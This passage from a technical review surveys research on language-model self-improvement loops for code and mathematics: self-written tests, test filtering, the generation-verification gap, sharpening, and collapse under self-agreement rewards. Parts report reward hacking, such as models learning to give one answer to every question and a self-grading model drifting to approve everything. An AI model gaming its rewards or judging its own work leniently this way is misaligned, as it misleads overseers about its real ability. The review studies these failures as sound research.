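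| Model | First program | After repair with trusted tests | After repair with self-written tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% |

All four models could repair code when the tests were right but made their code worse when they relied on their own tests. Only 44% to 59% of the test sets they wrote for HumanEval were entirely correct. Because most of the models' first programs were correct, more correct programs than wrong ones failed these tests.

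These figures also suggest that the mistakes within a test set are related. About 90% of GPT-4o's individual expected outputs were correct. If its errors were independent, only about a third of its sets of ten would have no errors, but 59% had none. The errors must therefore be concentrated in fewer tasks, as they would be if one misunderstanding made several tests wrong.

Models often repaired their programs better when they weren't shown the details of a failure. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned only that its program had failed, it scored 86.6% after two rounds, compared with 79.3% when it also saw the expected outputs. A wrong expected output gives the model a specific wrong target. On the harder problems of LiveCodeBench, where more of the first programs were wrong, repair with self-written tests raised GPT-4o's score from 46.0% to 49.1% without details and to 48.0% with them. The other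 three models did not improve on these problems.

The researchers also tried leaving out the expected outputs and the verdict. The model saw only how the program's variables changed as it ran and had to decide whether anything was wrong. After two rounds, all four models had gained on LiveCodeBench, but by no more than 1.6 points. This method avoids misleading test results, but the model still has to understand the task correctly.

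Newer models look much better at repair in *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026). Seven models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, had up to four chances to repair each failing program. The share of problems solved rose by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 on MBPP, mostly in the first two rounds.

However, the error messages came from the benchmark's own trusted tests, and the same tests decided whether the repair had worked. Arimbur contrasts these gains with the poor results of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B in the 2025 study and attributes the difference to progress in models. The source of the tests explains at least part of the difference, since the older model also improved when it had trusted tests. Arimbur's results show that current models can use correct feedback, but not what happens when the models write the tests themselves.

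The repair rate also depended on the kind of error. On HumanEval, the models eventually repaired about 77% of programs that used an undefined name and about 66% of those with invalid syntax, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong output. The interpreter reports the first two kinds of error, so a model can find them without knowing the correct output. Wrong outputs are harder to repair even with trusted tests, and a test based on a misreading of the task can hide them.

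### Filtering tests without a reference solution

Since wrong tests can hide mistakes and damage correct code, several researchers have tried to remove them without a verified solution. Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Meets Verification*, propose a method called ConVerTest, which works as follows:

1. The model writes the outline of each test, with an input but no expected output.
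2. It completes each outline several times, and the method keeps the most common version.
3. Separately, the model writes several programs. It asks itself questions about each one, such as whether it handles an empty list, and revises the program if the answers reveal a problem.
4. The method runs the programs on the tests and groups them as CodeT does.
5. The method chooses a program from the highest-scoring group to stand in for a verified solution, and discards every test that this program fails.

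The score is a variation on CodeT's:

$$\text{score} = (\text{tests passed}) \times \sqrt{\text{programs in the group}}$$

The square root reduces the influence of large groups. Suppose nine programs pass three tests and four other programs pass five. CodeT would give the larger group a higher score, 27 to 20, but ConVerTest would give the smaller group a higher score, 10 to 9.

The researchers tried the method on BigCodeBench-Hard and on LBPP, a set of 161 Python problems written to avoid overlap with older benchmarks. They counted a test as correct if the reference solution passed it.

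| Benchmark | Model | Correct tests, written in one step | After the vote | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard | GPT-5-mini | 61% | 72% | 86% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 62% | 76% | 91% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | Gemma 12B | 35% | 51% | 90% |
| LBPP | GPT-5-mini | 70% | 77% | 84% |
| LBPP | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 54% | 73% | 88% |
| LBPP | Gemma 12B | 38% | 53% | 84% |

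The filter kept 89% to 96% of the correct tests. It raised the share of correct tests most for Gemma on BigCodeBench-Hard, by 39 percentage points. The earlier steps mainly make the tests more thorough. On LBPP, 89% of Qwen3-Coder's tests were correct with the filter alone, about the same as with the complete method. GPT-5-mini's tests caught 42% of small, deliberately introduced faults without the earlier steps, down from 65% with them.

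ConVerTest generates tests from the description rather than from the candidate programs, so it avoids the harm that Konstantinou and colleagues measured. But the same model writes both the tests and the programs, and ConVerTest relies on agreement between them. Like CodeT, it can therefore choose a program with a mistake that most of the programs and tests share. In that case, its filter discards the correct tests that would expose the mistake. Taherkhani and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may not mean correctness when several wrong answers are consistent with one another.

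The wrong tests they found suggest that a model's tests could repeat the mistakes in its code. In a sample of 100 wrong tests, 28 expected behaviour that the task didn't ask for, 15 misunderstood the program's logic, 12 misread an edge case and 12 followed from an ambiguous or incomplete description. Another 19 called a function incorrectly, which usually shows up when the test runs. A model is more likely to repeat a misunderstanding of the task in its programs than an incorrect call.

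After filtering, 9% to 16% of the tests were still wrong. The stand-in solution passed all of these wrong tests and the reference solution failed them all, so the filter had removed the mistakes that appeared only in the tests and kept the ones that the code shared.

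## Why repeated self-improvement levels off

A self-improvement loop repeats the kind of filtering that ConVerTest does once, training the model each time on whatever passes. In Sol-Ver, which trained on programs and tests that agreed with each other, most of the gain in writing code came in the first of three rounds. Most research on this slowdown uses mathematics or logic puzzles because they are easy to grade, but the same reasoning applies to code that a model selects for itself.

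### How much one round can add

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the generation-verification gap its formal definition. Let f be a model and J(f) its accuracy. A judge g gives each answer y to a question x a weight w, such as 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. Filtering the model's answers this way gives a new distribution:

$$f_g(y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\, w_g(x,y)$$

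The gap is the accuracy that filtering adds:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

In self-improvement, the model is its own judge, so g = f. If a model is right 40% of the time and 54% of the answers it accepts are right, the gap is 14 points. Training then tries to make the model answer directly as it does after filtering. If training loses at most ε of the filtered accuracy, the next model satisfies

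$$J(f_{t+1}) \ge J(f_t) + \text{gap}(f_t) - \varepsilon$$

Song and colleagues measured the gap in Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Each model answered every question 128 times and judged each answer once. On mathematics, nearly every way of asking for a verdict left the smallest models without a positive gap. On trivia questions, Qwen2 models of every size had a gap below one percentage point, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering added 17 percentage points to Qwen2-72B's accuracy of 8.8%, but almost nothing to the accuracy of the smaller Qwen2 models. Filtering only helps if the model can carry out the check, even on a task like sudoku where checking a solution is easy in principle.

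The researchers then repeated the loop on school mathematics with four Qwen1.5 models, from 7B to 72B. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. When the 7B model labelled answers "correct" or "incorrect" without reasoning first, the gap nearly closed after one round. The 7B and 14B models also improved more in the first round than the gap could account for, because they had learned to write answers in the required format. A rise in a benchmark score can therefore overstate what a model has gained from judging its own work.

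### Fewer different answers

Song and colleagues suggest that self-improvement levels off because the model's answers become less varied. Over successive rounds, pass@k rose for small k but fell for large k. A model may fail to recognise a correct answer that it rarely gives, and training then makes that answer even rarer.

An example with two tasks shows how both changes can happen at once. Before training, a model solves one task in 50% of attempts and the other in 10%. Afterwards, it solves them in 90% and 0%. Its average accuracy on one attempt rises from 30% to 45%, but its average chance of at least one success in 20 attempts falls from 94% to 50%. Best-of-n can no longer solve the second task, because it can only select from programs the model writes.

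Even a perfect judge doesn't fully prevent this loss. If 5% of the programs a model writes for a task are correct, a batch of eight will contain no correct program about two-thirds of the time. The judge then rejects all eight, and the task contributes nothing to that round of training.

Unlike the 2024 work, later studies found that loops can improve for more than three rounds and that diversity doesn't always fall before accuracy stops rising. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six loops on Qwen3-4B for 15 rounds each, and accuracy peaked between rounds 4 and 9. Rounds differ in length between studies, so the number of rounds matters less than the shrinking gains.

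In the simplest of these loops, accuracy peaked at round 4. The average number of different correct solutions in eight attempts at a problem hardly changed before then, from 2.7 at round 2 to 2.6 at round 4, but it fell to 1.4 by round 15 as accuracy also fell. In this loop, the loss of diversity seems to have accompanied the later decline rather than caused the levelling off, though eight attempts may be too few to detect an early loss of rare answers.

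### A worked example

A loop can also level off because the model accepts some mistakes as readily as correct answers. Suppose a model writes many programs for the "at most n" task. Of these, 40% are right, 30% contain a slip the model can detect, such as a missing `return`, and 30% count only the values below n, a misreading it can't detect. The model accepts 80% of the right programs, 10% of those with slips and 80% of the misreadings. It then learns to write each kind of program in the same proportion as it appeared among the accepted ones.

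Out of 100 programs, the model accepts 59, of which 32 are right, 3 have slips and 24 are based on misreadings. After training, it is therefore right 54.2% of the time (32/59). The table repeats the calculation.

| Rounds completed | Right | Slips | Misreadings | Gain available from the next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 14.2 points |
| 1 | 54.2% | 5.1% | 40.7% | 2.5 points |
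| 2 | 56.8% | 0.7% | 42.6% | 0.3 points |
| 3 | 57.1% | 0.1% | 42.8% | less than 0.1 points |

Each round cuts slips to an eighth of their former number relative to right programs. It leaves the ratio of right programs to misreadings at 4 to 3, because the model accepts both at the same rate. After t rounds, accuracy is

$$\frac{0.4}{0.7 + 0.3/8^{t}}$$

which approaches 4/7, or 57.1%. The model is then wrong 43% of the time, and nearly every mistake is one that it can't detect. Meanwhile, the share of its own programs that it accepts has risen from 59% to 80%, so its verdicts make it look better than it is.

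The example assumes that acceptance rates never change, that training copies the accepted mixture exactly, and that practice on one task doesn't help with another. The result is sensitive to the acceptance rates. If the model accepted only 70% of the misreadings, accuracy would keep rising, reaching 66% after three rounds and passing 90% after 15. If it accepted 90% of them, accuracy would rise to 52% in the first round and then fall, as it does in loops that lose their gains.

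A loop could therefore go further if its judge improved too. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) describes a judge that is a running average of the model's recent versions, so it changes as the model learns. This helps only if the judge gets better at rejecting the mistakes it used to miss. Combining several kinds of check may also help. When Song and colleagues kept only the answers that passed two different checks by Qwen2-1.5B, the gap was 7.7 points, compared with 5.3 and 2.8 for the checks separately.

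### What a trusted answer can still add

If a self-improvement loop levels off because of the model's own verdicts, better verdicts should restart the improvement. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested this with puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which from what they say.

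Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, wrote several answers to each puzzle and judged each answer several times. The researchers kept the answers on which its verdicts mostly agreed, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. They trained it on puzzles with two or three people and tested it on puzzles with two to eight.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
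| None | 31.0% |
| One round with its own verdicts | 40.7% |
| Two rounds with its own verdicts | 43.3% |
| Three rounds with its own verdicts | 44.1% |
| One round with its own verdicts, then one with the true answers | 53.2% |
| Two rounds with its own verdicts, then one with the true answers | 52.6% |

The gains from self-judgement shrank from 9.7 points to 2.6 and then 0.8. The last gain may be chance, because two stricter rules for accepting answers gave 42.5% and 40.4% in the third round. A single round with the true answers then added 9 to 13 points, so the model could still learn from these puzzles even though its own verdicts no longer helped it do so.

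Self-judgement can work nearly as well as true answers. When Gemma 3 12B revised its answers in response to its own criticism, training on the results brought it to 52.8%, compared with 53.6% with true answers. However, this took much more computation, and the smaller model reached only 42.2% with the same method.

Improvement also levels off when several models train together. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), three small models learned from one another's answers to mathematics problems. They improved in the first few passes through the data, but later passes brought smaller gains or small ups and downs.

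### Sharpening what a model already knows

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, argue that a model can learn from its own answers, even though they contain no information it lacks, because it can hold knowledge that rarely appears in those answers. They use the term sharpening for bringing out this knowledge by training the model on the answers it already rates highest, so that it gives them more often.

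In the simplest form of self-judgement, the best answer is the one to which the model assigns the highest probability. The model can easily calculate the probability of a given answer, but finding the most probable one is much harder because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length. In the worst case, the search is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known.

Suppose a model begins a program with a loop 60% of the time and with a sort 40% of the time. After the loop, it finishes in one of five equally likely ways, so each of those programs has a probability of 12%. After the sort, it writes the same ending 90% of the time, so that program has a probability of 36%. If the model always takes the more likely next step, it starts with the loop and never writes its most probable program. But a batch of eight samples contains that program about 97% of the time, and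 the model can pick it out by comparing probabilities. Training on the programs it picks raises the chance of writing the most probable program in one attempt from 36% to about 97%.

The example also shows why the gains stop. After one round, the model already writes its preferred program almost every time, so another round can add at most three points. Sharpening moves the search from inference to training, and this needs to happen only once.

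Huang and colleagues prove that this kind of training works under certain conditions. They measure how hard the preferred answer y* is to find with a coverage coefficient, the average over questions of one divided by its probability:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

C is about 2.8 if the preferred answer has a probability of 36% on every question, and 1,000 if that probability is one in a thousand. For any method that only samples answers and computes their probabilities, the number of samples needed grows almost in proportion to C. The model must also be able to represent the distribution of selected answers. The reinforcement learning version needs the preferred answer to be more probable than the runner-up by some fixed factor. With active exploration, this version can sometimes succeed even when C is large, but only under further assumptions about the model.

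These results concern only whether the model learns to give its preferred answer, which may be wrong. If the most probable program in the example counts only the values below n, sharpening still makes the model write it 97% of the time. However, the researchers found that preference and correctness often go together. In tests of seven models on six kinds of task, choosing the most probable of 50 answers often beat building one answer from the most likely next token at each step. For some of the models and tasks, they also trained on the chosen answers, and this improved accuracy too.

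Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the slowdown with a simple equation. They assume that the gap drives learning and that a model gets better at answering faster than it gets better at judging. The gap G then shrinks exponentially towards a limit:

$$G(t) \approx G_\infty + (G_0 - G_\infty)\,e^{-\kappa t}$$

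Here t is the amount of training, G₀ is the starting gap and κ sets the speed. The curve fits their experiments well, but they measured how certain the models were of their answers, and a model can become more certain of a wrong answer. They also found that limited outside help with judging raises the final result by about the same amount whenever it is given. Qi and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since true answers brought accuracy to about 53% whether they were introduced in the second round or the third.

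### When every accepted program is correct

Self-improvement can level off even when the verdicts on the code are correct. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, used an exact checker. Given two examples of a text transformation, such as rewriting a date, Qwen3-4B wrote a short program to perform it. The checker ran each program on those two examples and on others the model had not been given. Only programs that passed them all were used in the next round of training.

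Strozzi reports that gains slowed overall across four training runs. In one run, the share of easier tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 6.4 points in the first round and 2.3 in the second, although the gains on harder tasks were 3.2 and then 3.9 points. In all four runs, the trained model solved more tasks than the original when each wrote eight programs per task, but fewer when each wrote 64. Training had made working programs more common on some tasks without increasing the number of tasks the model could solve with enough attempts.

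We would expect this from sharpening. An exact checker can recognise a correct program for the model, so the remaining limit is that the model hardly ever writes one. The evidence comes from one small model and a few rounds. Strozzi notes that a project called ProRL, which used much longer reinforcement learning on varied tasks, did produce solutions to problems that the original model never solved in any number of attempts tried.

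### Measuring whether anything is left to learn

Wang and colleagues express the limit of a closed loop mathematically. Let X be the ability that the model is trying to acquire and Pₜ its parameters after round t. If neither the writing of new answers nor the training uses anything from outside, then

$$I(P_{t+1}; X) \le I(P_t; X)$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Accuracy can still rise, because training can make existing information easier to use. The inequality therefore shows that a closed loop has a limit but not when the loop will reach it.

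To estimate that, Wang and colleagues propose a measure called learnable information gain. After each round, they train a small language model on the questions and answers from that round. They then measure how badly it predicts the text of the next round, using the average negative log-probability per token, and subtract the same score for the text it trained on:

$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}(D_{t-1})$$

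Here Dₜ is the data from round t, and C is unrelated to the coverage coefficient. If the small model scores 2.0 on the old round and 2.3 on the new one, the gain is 0.3, a sign that the new round contains something unfamiliar. If both scores are 2.0, the loop is probably repeating itself. When the small model matches the old round exactly, the gain equals the divergence between the two rounds plus the change in how varied the text is.

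The researchers stop a loop when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row. In all six loops, the gain first dropped below that level one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. In a loop that wrote code for MBPP, the drop also came before the peak. The gain fell below the threshold in round 5, and accuracy peaked at 59.1% in round 6.

| When the loop stops | Average accuracy over six loops |
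|---|---|
| After round 15 | 39.0% |
| When the information gain stays low | 46.3% |
| When accuracy on held-out questions stops rising | 47.0% |
| At the best round, chosen with hindsight | 47.2% |

Held-out questions with trusted answers worked slightly better than the new measure, so the measure is most useful when no such questions exist. It detects unfamiliar text whether or not that text is useful, so a loop that kept producing new kinds of nonsense could also score well. It can also react late when the subject changes. After a switch from mathematics to code, the warning from a small model trained on the mathematics came two rounds after the peak. Retraining that model on the first round of code moved the warning to one round before the peak.

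Wang and colleagues also continued past the stopping point with questions from public mathematics collections, choosing unfamiliar ones that resembled those the model seemed to get wrong. They discarded the published solutions, so the model still had to produce and check its own answers. This raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 53.6% to 55.7%. New questions can therefore help even without trusted answers, at least for a while.

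### Tasks that look new but aren't

A loop that writes its own questions may run out of new ones without any visible sign. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied this in R-Zero, an earlier system in which one model writes questions and another answers each one several times, treating the most common answer as correct. The question writer earns the highest reward when about half of the answers agree, and it loses reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch.

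That repetition penalty fell during training, even though GPT-4o, as an outside judge, found that the share of new questions that repeated an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%. The penalty missed these repeats because it compared only the wording, and only within one batch. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits may need the same method as one about cars and wheels. In code, "count the students who scored at most 50" and "count the parcels that weigh no more than 5 kg" share few words, but the same program solves both. A model can practise such questions for many rounds without meeting a new kind of edge case.

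R-Diverse compares questions by the methods needed to solve them. A separate coding model turns each question into a short Python program with neutral variable names, and another model converts the program into a list of numbers. Questions with similar lists probably need similar methods. The system stores the questions accepted in all earlier rounds and penalises new ones that are close to any single old question or to the whole collection. It also mixes some old questions into each round so that the answering model keeps the ability to solve them.

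The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Start | R-Diverse, round 3 | R-Diverse, round 5 | R-Zero, best round | R-Zero, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6% | 50.7% | 52.6% | 49.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 55.4% | 56.5% | 54.7% | 53.1% |

With the 4B model, the share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53%. Removing the memory of earlier questions lowered the model's final score to 49.6%, and removing the comparison of methods lowered it to 50.5%. Both parts therefore help, but they depend on models from outside the loop.

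R-Diverse delays the levelling off but doesn't prevent it. The 4B model gained about 2.7 points a round over the first three rounds and less than 1 over the next two. When Wang and colleagues ran R-Diverse for 15 rounds, its accuracy on their test peaked at 49.9% in round 8 and fell to 45.5% by the end. More varied questions also don't correct a wrong majority answer.

The difficulty of the questions seems to matter as well as variety. *Better, Faster* (2026) trained a 1.5B model for five rounds on medical exam questions. With two standard methods, accuracy rose and then fell, possibly because easy questions dominated the training data. With a method that collected more answers to hard questions, accuracy kept rising, but by less each round.

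### Restarting with reference solutions

If a model has stopped improving because it never solves the remaining problems, a reference solution can guide it to a correct answer. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Steer, Don't Tell* on two models that had levelled off during reinforcement learning on mathematics. The training had used trusted answers, so poor self-judgement did not cause the plateau. Qwen3-8B had failed all 64 attempts at each of 197 problems, so it had no correct attempts at them to learn from.

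The obvious approach is to show the model the solution and train it on the explanation it writes. But such explanations often depend on having seen the solution. They may take an unexplained leap to the right idea or mention a hint that won't be there next time. Wu and colleagues instead use the solution to steer the model through steps that it might have taken anyway:

1. The model compares one of its failed attempts with the reference solution and writes a hint about what went wrong. The hint must not reveal the answer.
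2. The method looks for points in the failed attempt where the hint would most change the model's next token. It picks one of the ten strongest and keeps the text before it.
3. The model continues from there with the hint, but it may use only tokens that it would have chosen with a probability above 2% without the hint.
4. A checker compares the final answer with the trusted one. If it is wrong, the new attempt goes back to step 1, for up to four rounds.

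If p is the model's probability for the next token v without the hint and q its probability with the hint, step 3 samples from

$$\hat{q}(v) \propto q(v) \times \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p(v) > 0.02 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, the hint might give token A a probability of 10%, B 30% and D 60%, although the model would almost never write D without the hint. The method excludes D and rescales the others, so A gets 25% and B gets 75%. The hint therefore changes the model's choice between steps it was already reasonably likely to write.

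This restriction makes correct answers harder to obtain. In a single round with 16 continuations per problem, the model solved 93% of the 197 problems when it could use the hints freely, but 32% under the restriction. However, phrases that revealed the hint appeared about 25 times per attempt without the restriction and almost never with it. After four rounds, the model had solved 147 problems (75%) under the restriction. Using the same number of continuations to correct 64 failed attempts per problem once each solved only 102, so correcting earlier corrections helped.

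The researchers then trained the models on these solutions and resumed reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy on three recent mathematics competitions.

| Training after the plateau | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| More reinforcement learning | 52.2% | 61.9% |
| Explanations written with the solution in view | 47.7% | 62.0% |
| Continuous guidance from a copy that sees the solution | 53.0% | 64.1% |
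| Steered solutions | 57.4% | 66.8% |

Steering beat continued reinforcement learning by 5.2 and 4.9 points. Learning from explanations written with access to the solution made the smaller model worse and hardly changed the larger one. Each figure comes from the model version that scored best on these same competitions, so all the figures are probably a little high.

The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 66.0% to 72.6% for the 4B model, but only from 78.9% to 80.1% for the 8B model. Much of the 8B model's gain therefore came from more reliably solving problems it could already solve sometimes. Wu and colleagues did not test code, where a verified solution could provide the hints and trusted tests could check the results.

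## Why some self-improvement loops collapse

A self-improvement loop collapses when further training destroys its earlier gains, rather than just failing to add to them. The model can end up worse than it was at the start. One cause is rewarding something that usually accompanies correct answers but can occur without them, such as agreement among the model's own answers.

### How agreement can reward a wrong answer

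A self-agreement reward pays an answer for matching the model's other answers to the same question. If the model answers n times and k of those answers are the same, each of the k earns

$$r = \frac{k}{n}$$

The reward is often 1 for the most common answer and 0 for any other. Training then usually uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each answer relative to its group.

Suppose a model has to predict what the correct "at most n" program returns for the list 3, 5, 5, 8 with n = 5. The right answer is 3, but a model that reads `<=` as `<` answers 1. The table shows four possible groups of 16 answers.

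| The 16 answers | Reward for a right answer | Reward for a wrong answer | Score of a right answer | Score of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 right, 10 wrong in different ways | 0.38 | 0.06 | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| 4 right, 12 that say 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −1.7 | +0.6 |
| 1 right, 15 that say 1 | 0.06 | 0.94 | −3.9 | +0.3 |
| 16 that say 1 | | 1.00 | | 0 |

In the first group, training favours the right answer even though most answers are wrong. In the next two, it favours the wrong one, and the penalty for a right answer grows as right answers become rarer. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows that under majority voting this penalty grows without limit as the group approaches full agreement. Sixteen identical wrong answers earn the maximum reward, just as 16 right ones would. Their scores are then all zero, so that group does nothing to correct the model.

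### One answer for every question

Training on agreement often works well at first. Wilson (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explains that this is because the effects of wrong majority votes on the model largely cancel out when the errors on different questions are unrelated. Flipping up to 30% of the true labels at random left the direction of training intact, but flipping the same share by a shared rule destroyed it. Errors from a misreading that recurs across many tasks are more like labels flipped by a shared rule.

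Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, continued such training past its early success. They rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for matching the majority of its 32 answers to each mathematics problem. At its peak, the model's accuracy on new problems was about twice what it had been before this training. On the hardest of three training sets, a collection of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply while the reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question, which maximizes the reward because identical answers always agree.

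It isn't obvious why training on one question should damage the answers to others. If the model only settled on its most common answer to each question, the harm would be limited. For example, a model might answer three questions correctly 60%, 30% and 30% of the time, and give one particular wrong answer to each of the last two 50% of the time. Always giving its most common answers would change its accuracy to 100%, 0% and 0%, so the average would fall from 40% to 33%, which is still far from zero.

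A fall to almost zero requires the questions to influence one another, which they do because the same parameters produce every answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) argues that this sharing, combined with the majority reward, drives a model towards one answer for all inputs. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) tested the idea by giving neural networks a component that moves all answers in the same direction. More runs collapsed as this component got stronger, until virtually all did.

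Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to delay or avoid the collapse: stopping training when accuracy fell on a few problems with trusted answers, training on the original model's majority answers without ever updating them, or training only on the easiest third of the problems. Fixed answers worked about as well as constantly updated ones, so updating added risk without much benefit.

### Rise and fall under five rewards

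He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, looked for a reward that would avoid the problem. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with five rewards that needed no true answers. One used majority voting, and the other four measured the model's confidence in its own text.

Under nearly all settings, accuracy rose and then fell, but the rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer produced very short answers, since every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty produced repetitive text, because repeated words are easy to predict. Majority voting declined more slowly, but even with the most stable settings found, it collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

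They also proved a result about majority voting. If p is the probability of the majority answer, a full update changes its odds to

$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous version. If the factor is 2, an answer with a probability of 40% rises to 57%, 73% and then 84%. Actual training steps are smaller, but they go the same way. As with sharpening, the outcome depends on whether the answers the model initially prefers tend to be correct. When the researchers trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using one of the confidence rewards, only three answers changed between right and wrong. On the other 22 problems, the model just became surer of the answer it already had.

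The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes, but when two answers start close together, chance can decide between them. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this with multiple-choice questions in *The Race Is Decided Early!*. In the simplest version of their theory, the runner-up wins if random variation in the early votes exceeds the leader's initial advantage. If that advantage is half the standard deviation of the variation, the runner-up wins about 31% of the time. The winner is settled early in training. One answer reached a probability of 95% on 1,792 of the questions that the researchers kept training on, and none of those questions later switched to another answer. A more detailed version of the theory predicted the winners before training began.

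He and colleagues propose predicting how a whole model will fare from its Model Collapse Step, the step at which the accuracy of the rewards falls below 1%. This ranged from 14 to 195 steps across seven models. Models that collapsed later gained more from ordinary training with true answers, and measuring the collapse step took less than a fifth of the tokens that such training used. The measurement does require true answers, contrary to what He and colleagues say, because they define reward accuracy by comparison with true rewards.

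The amount of training data also affects whether a model collapses. The model stayed stable for 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems, but collapsed with 512 or more. Training on 32 problems improved accuracy on other problems even when almost every majority answer was wrong. However, accuracy on the training problems themselves can still fall. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 1.5B model trained on a single year's AIME problems, where its majority answers were nearly all wrong. Agreement among its answers approached 100% while its accuracy on those problems fell to zero.

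A model that grades its answers one by one can fail in a similar way. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), the same model wrote responses and judged whether they met a list of requirements. It could raise its reward by writing better responses or by judging more leniently, and without safeguards it drifted towards approving everything. Its score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points in 400 steps and ended well below its starting level.

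### A gate on the training tasks

All the mathematics problems in these studies came from people, and each had a definite answer. A loop that writes its own tasks may also produce tasks that have none. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, compared the effect of the reward with that of a data gate, a rule deciding which model-written tasks may enter training. As in Absolute Zero, one model, here Qwen3-4B-Base, both wrote the tasks and solved them:

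1. As task writer, the model produces a Python function and an input, and claims an output.
2. A computer runs the function on the input.
3. The gate, if switched on, admits the task only if the function runs successfully and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, every readable task enters.
4. As solver, the model predicts the output 16 times.
5. GRPO updates the model in both roles.

The solver was rewarded either for matching Python's output or for self-agreement, scored as k/16. The task writer's reward increased with the solver's failure rate, measured against either Python's output or the output the task writer had claimed.

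Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a simpler version of the task, which replaces Python with a small language of 15 operations, such as addition and "take the larger", on two whole numbers. The language was new to the model, and each valid program in it deterministically returns one whole number. Before training, accuracy was about 14% in Python and 53% in the small language.

| Gate | Task writer judged by | Solver rewarded for | Python accuracy | Twin accuracy |
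|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Python or twin interpreter | matching the interpreter | 71% | 61% |
| On | Python or twin interpreter | self-agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | its own claims | self-agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Python or twin interpreter | matching the interpreter | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | its own claims | matching the interpreter | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Python or twin interpreter | self-agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
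| Off | its own claims | self-agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, accuracy rose from 14% to between 67% and 71% with the gate under every reward tested, and fell below 1% without it. Skill at predicting inputs and writing code rose or fell with accuracy. Some of the rise may come from an untuned model learning to answer in the required form, but that can't explain the difference the gate made.

The runs without a gate failed in two ways. With self-agreement, the solver's answers became almost unanimous and almost all wrong within about 200 steps. With Python's output as the answer key, the task pool filled with programs whose output depends on details such as the order in which Python happens to store a set, so a sensible prediction might not match the recorded output. This is a better explanation of why the solver stopped learning than of why its accuracy fell from 14% to nearly zero.

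The results from the twin support this division. A program in the twin always gives the same output each time it runs. A solver rewarded for matching the interpreter stayed near its starting accuracy there without the gate, but one rewarded for self-agreement still collapsed. Pu and colleagues' claim that no reward is enough without a gate therefore holds in Python but not in the twin. The twin scores come from 150 test programs per run, so gaps of a few points may be chance, but the falls to 38% and 18% are too large to be chance.

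The gate also supplies outside information. The most self-reliant run with a gate reached 67% without any feedback from Python on whether the solver's predictions were right. But Python had executed every program and removed those that crashed or gave varying outputs. The result shows that a loop can learn from as little outside information as one yes-or-no verdict per program, but not that it can learn from none.

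Well-formed tasks don't guarantee stability either. The DAPO problems all have definite answers, like tasks that have passed a strict gate, but training on agreement still collapsed. Pu and colleagues trained for at most 700 steps with eight questions each, or 5,600 questions counting repeats. The most stable run by He and colleagues went through about 70,000 questions before it failed. The gated runs might also have declined if they had continued.

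### A leaking gate and a better task writer

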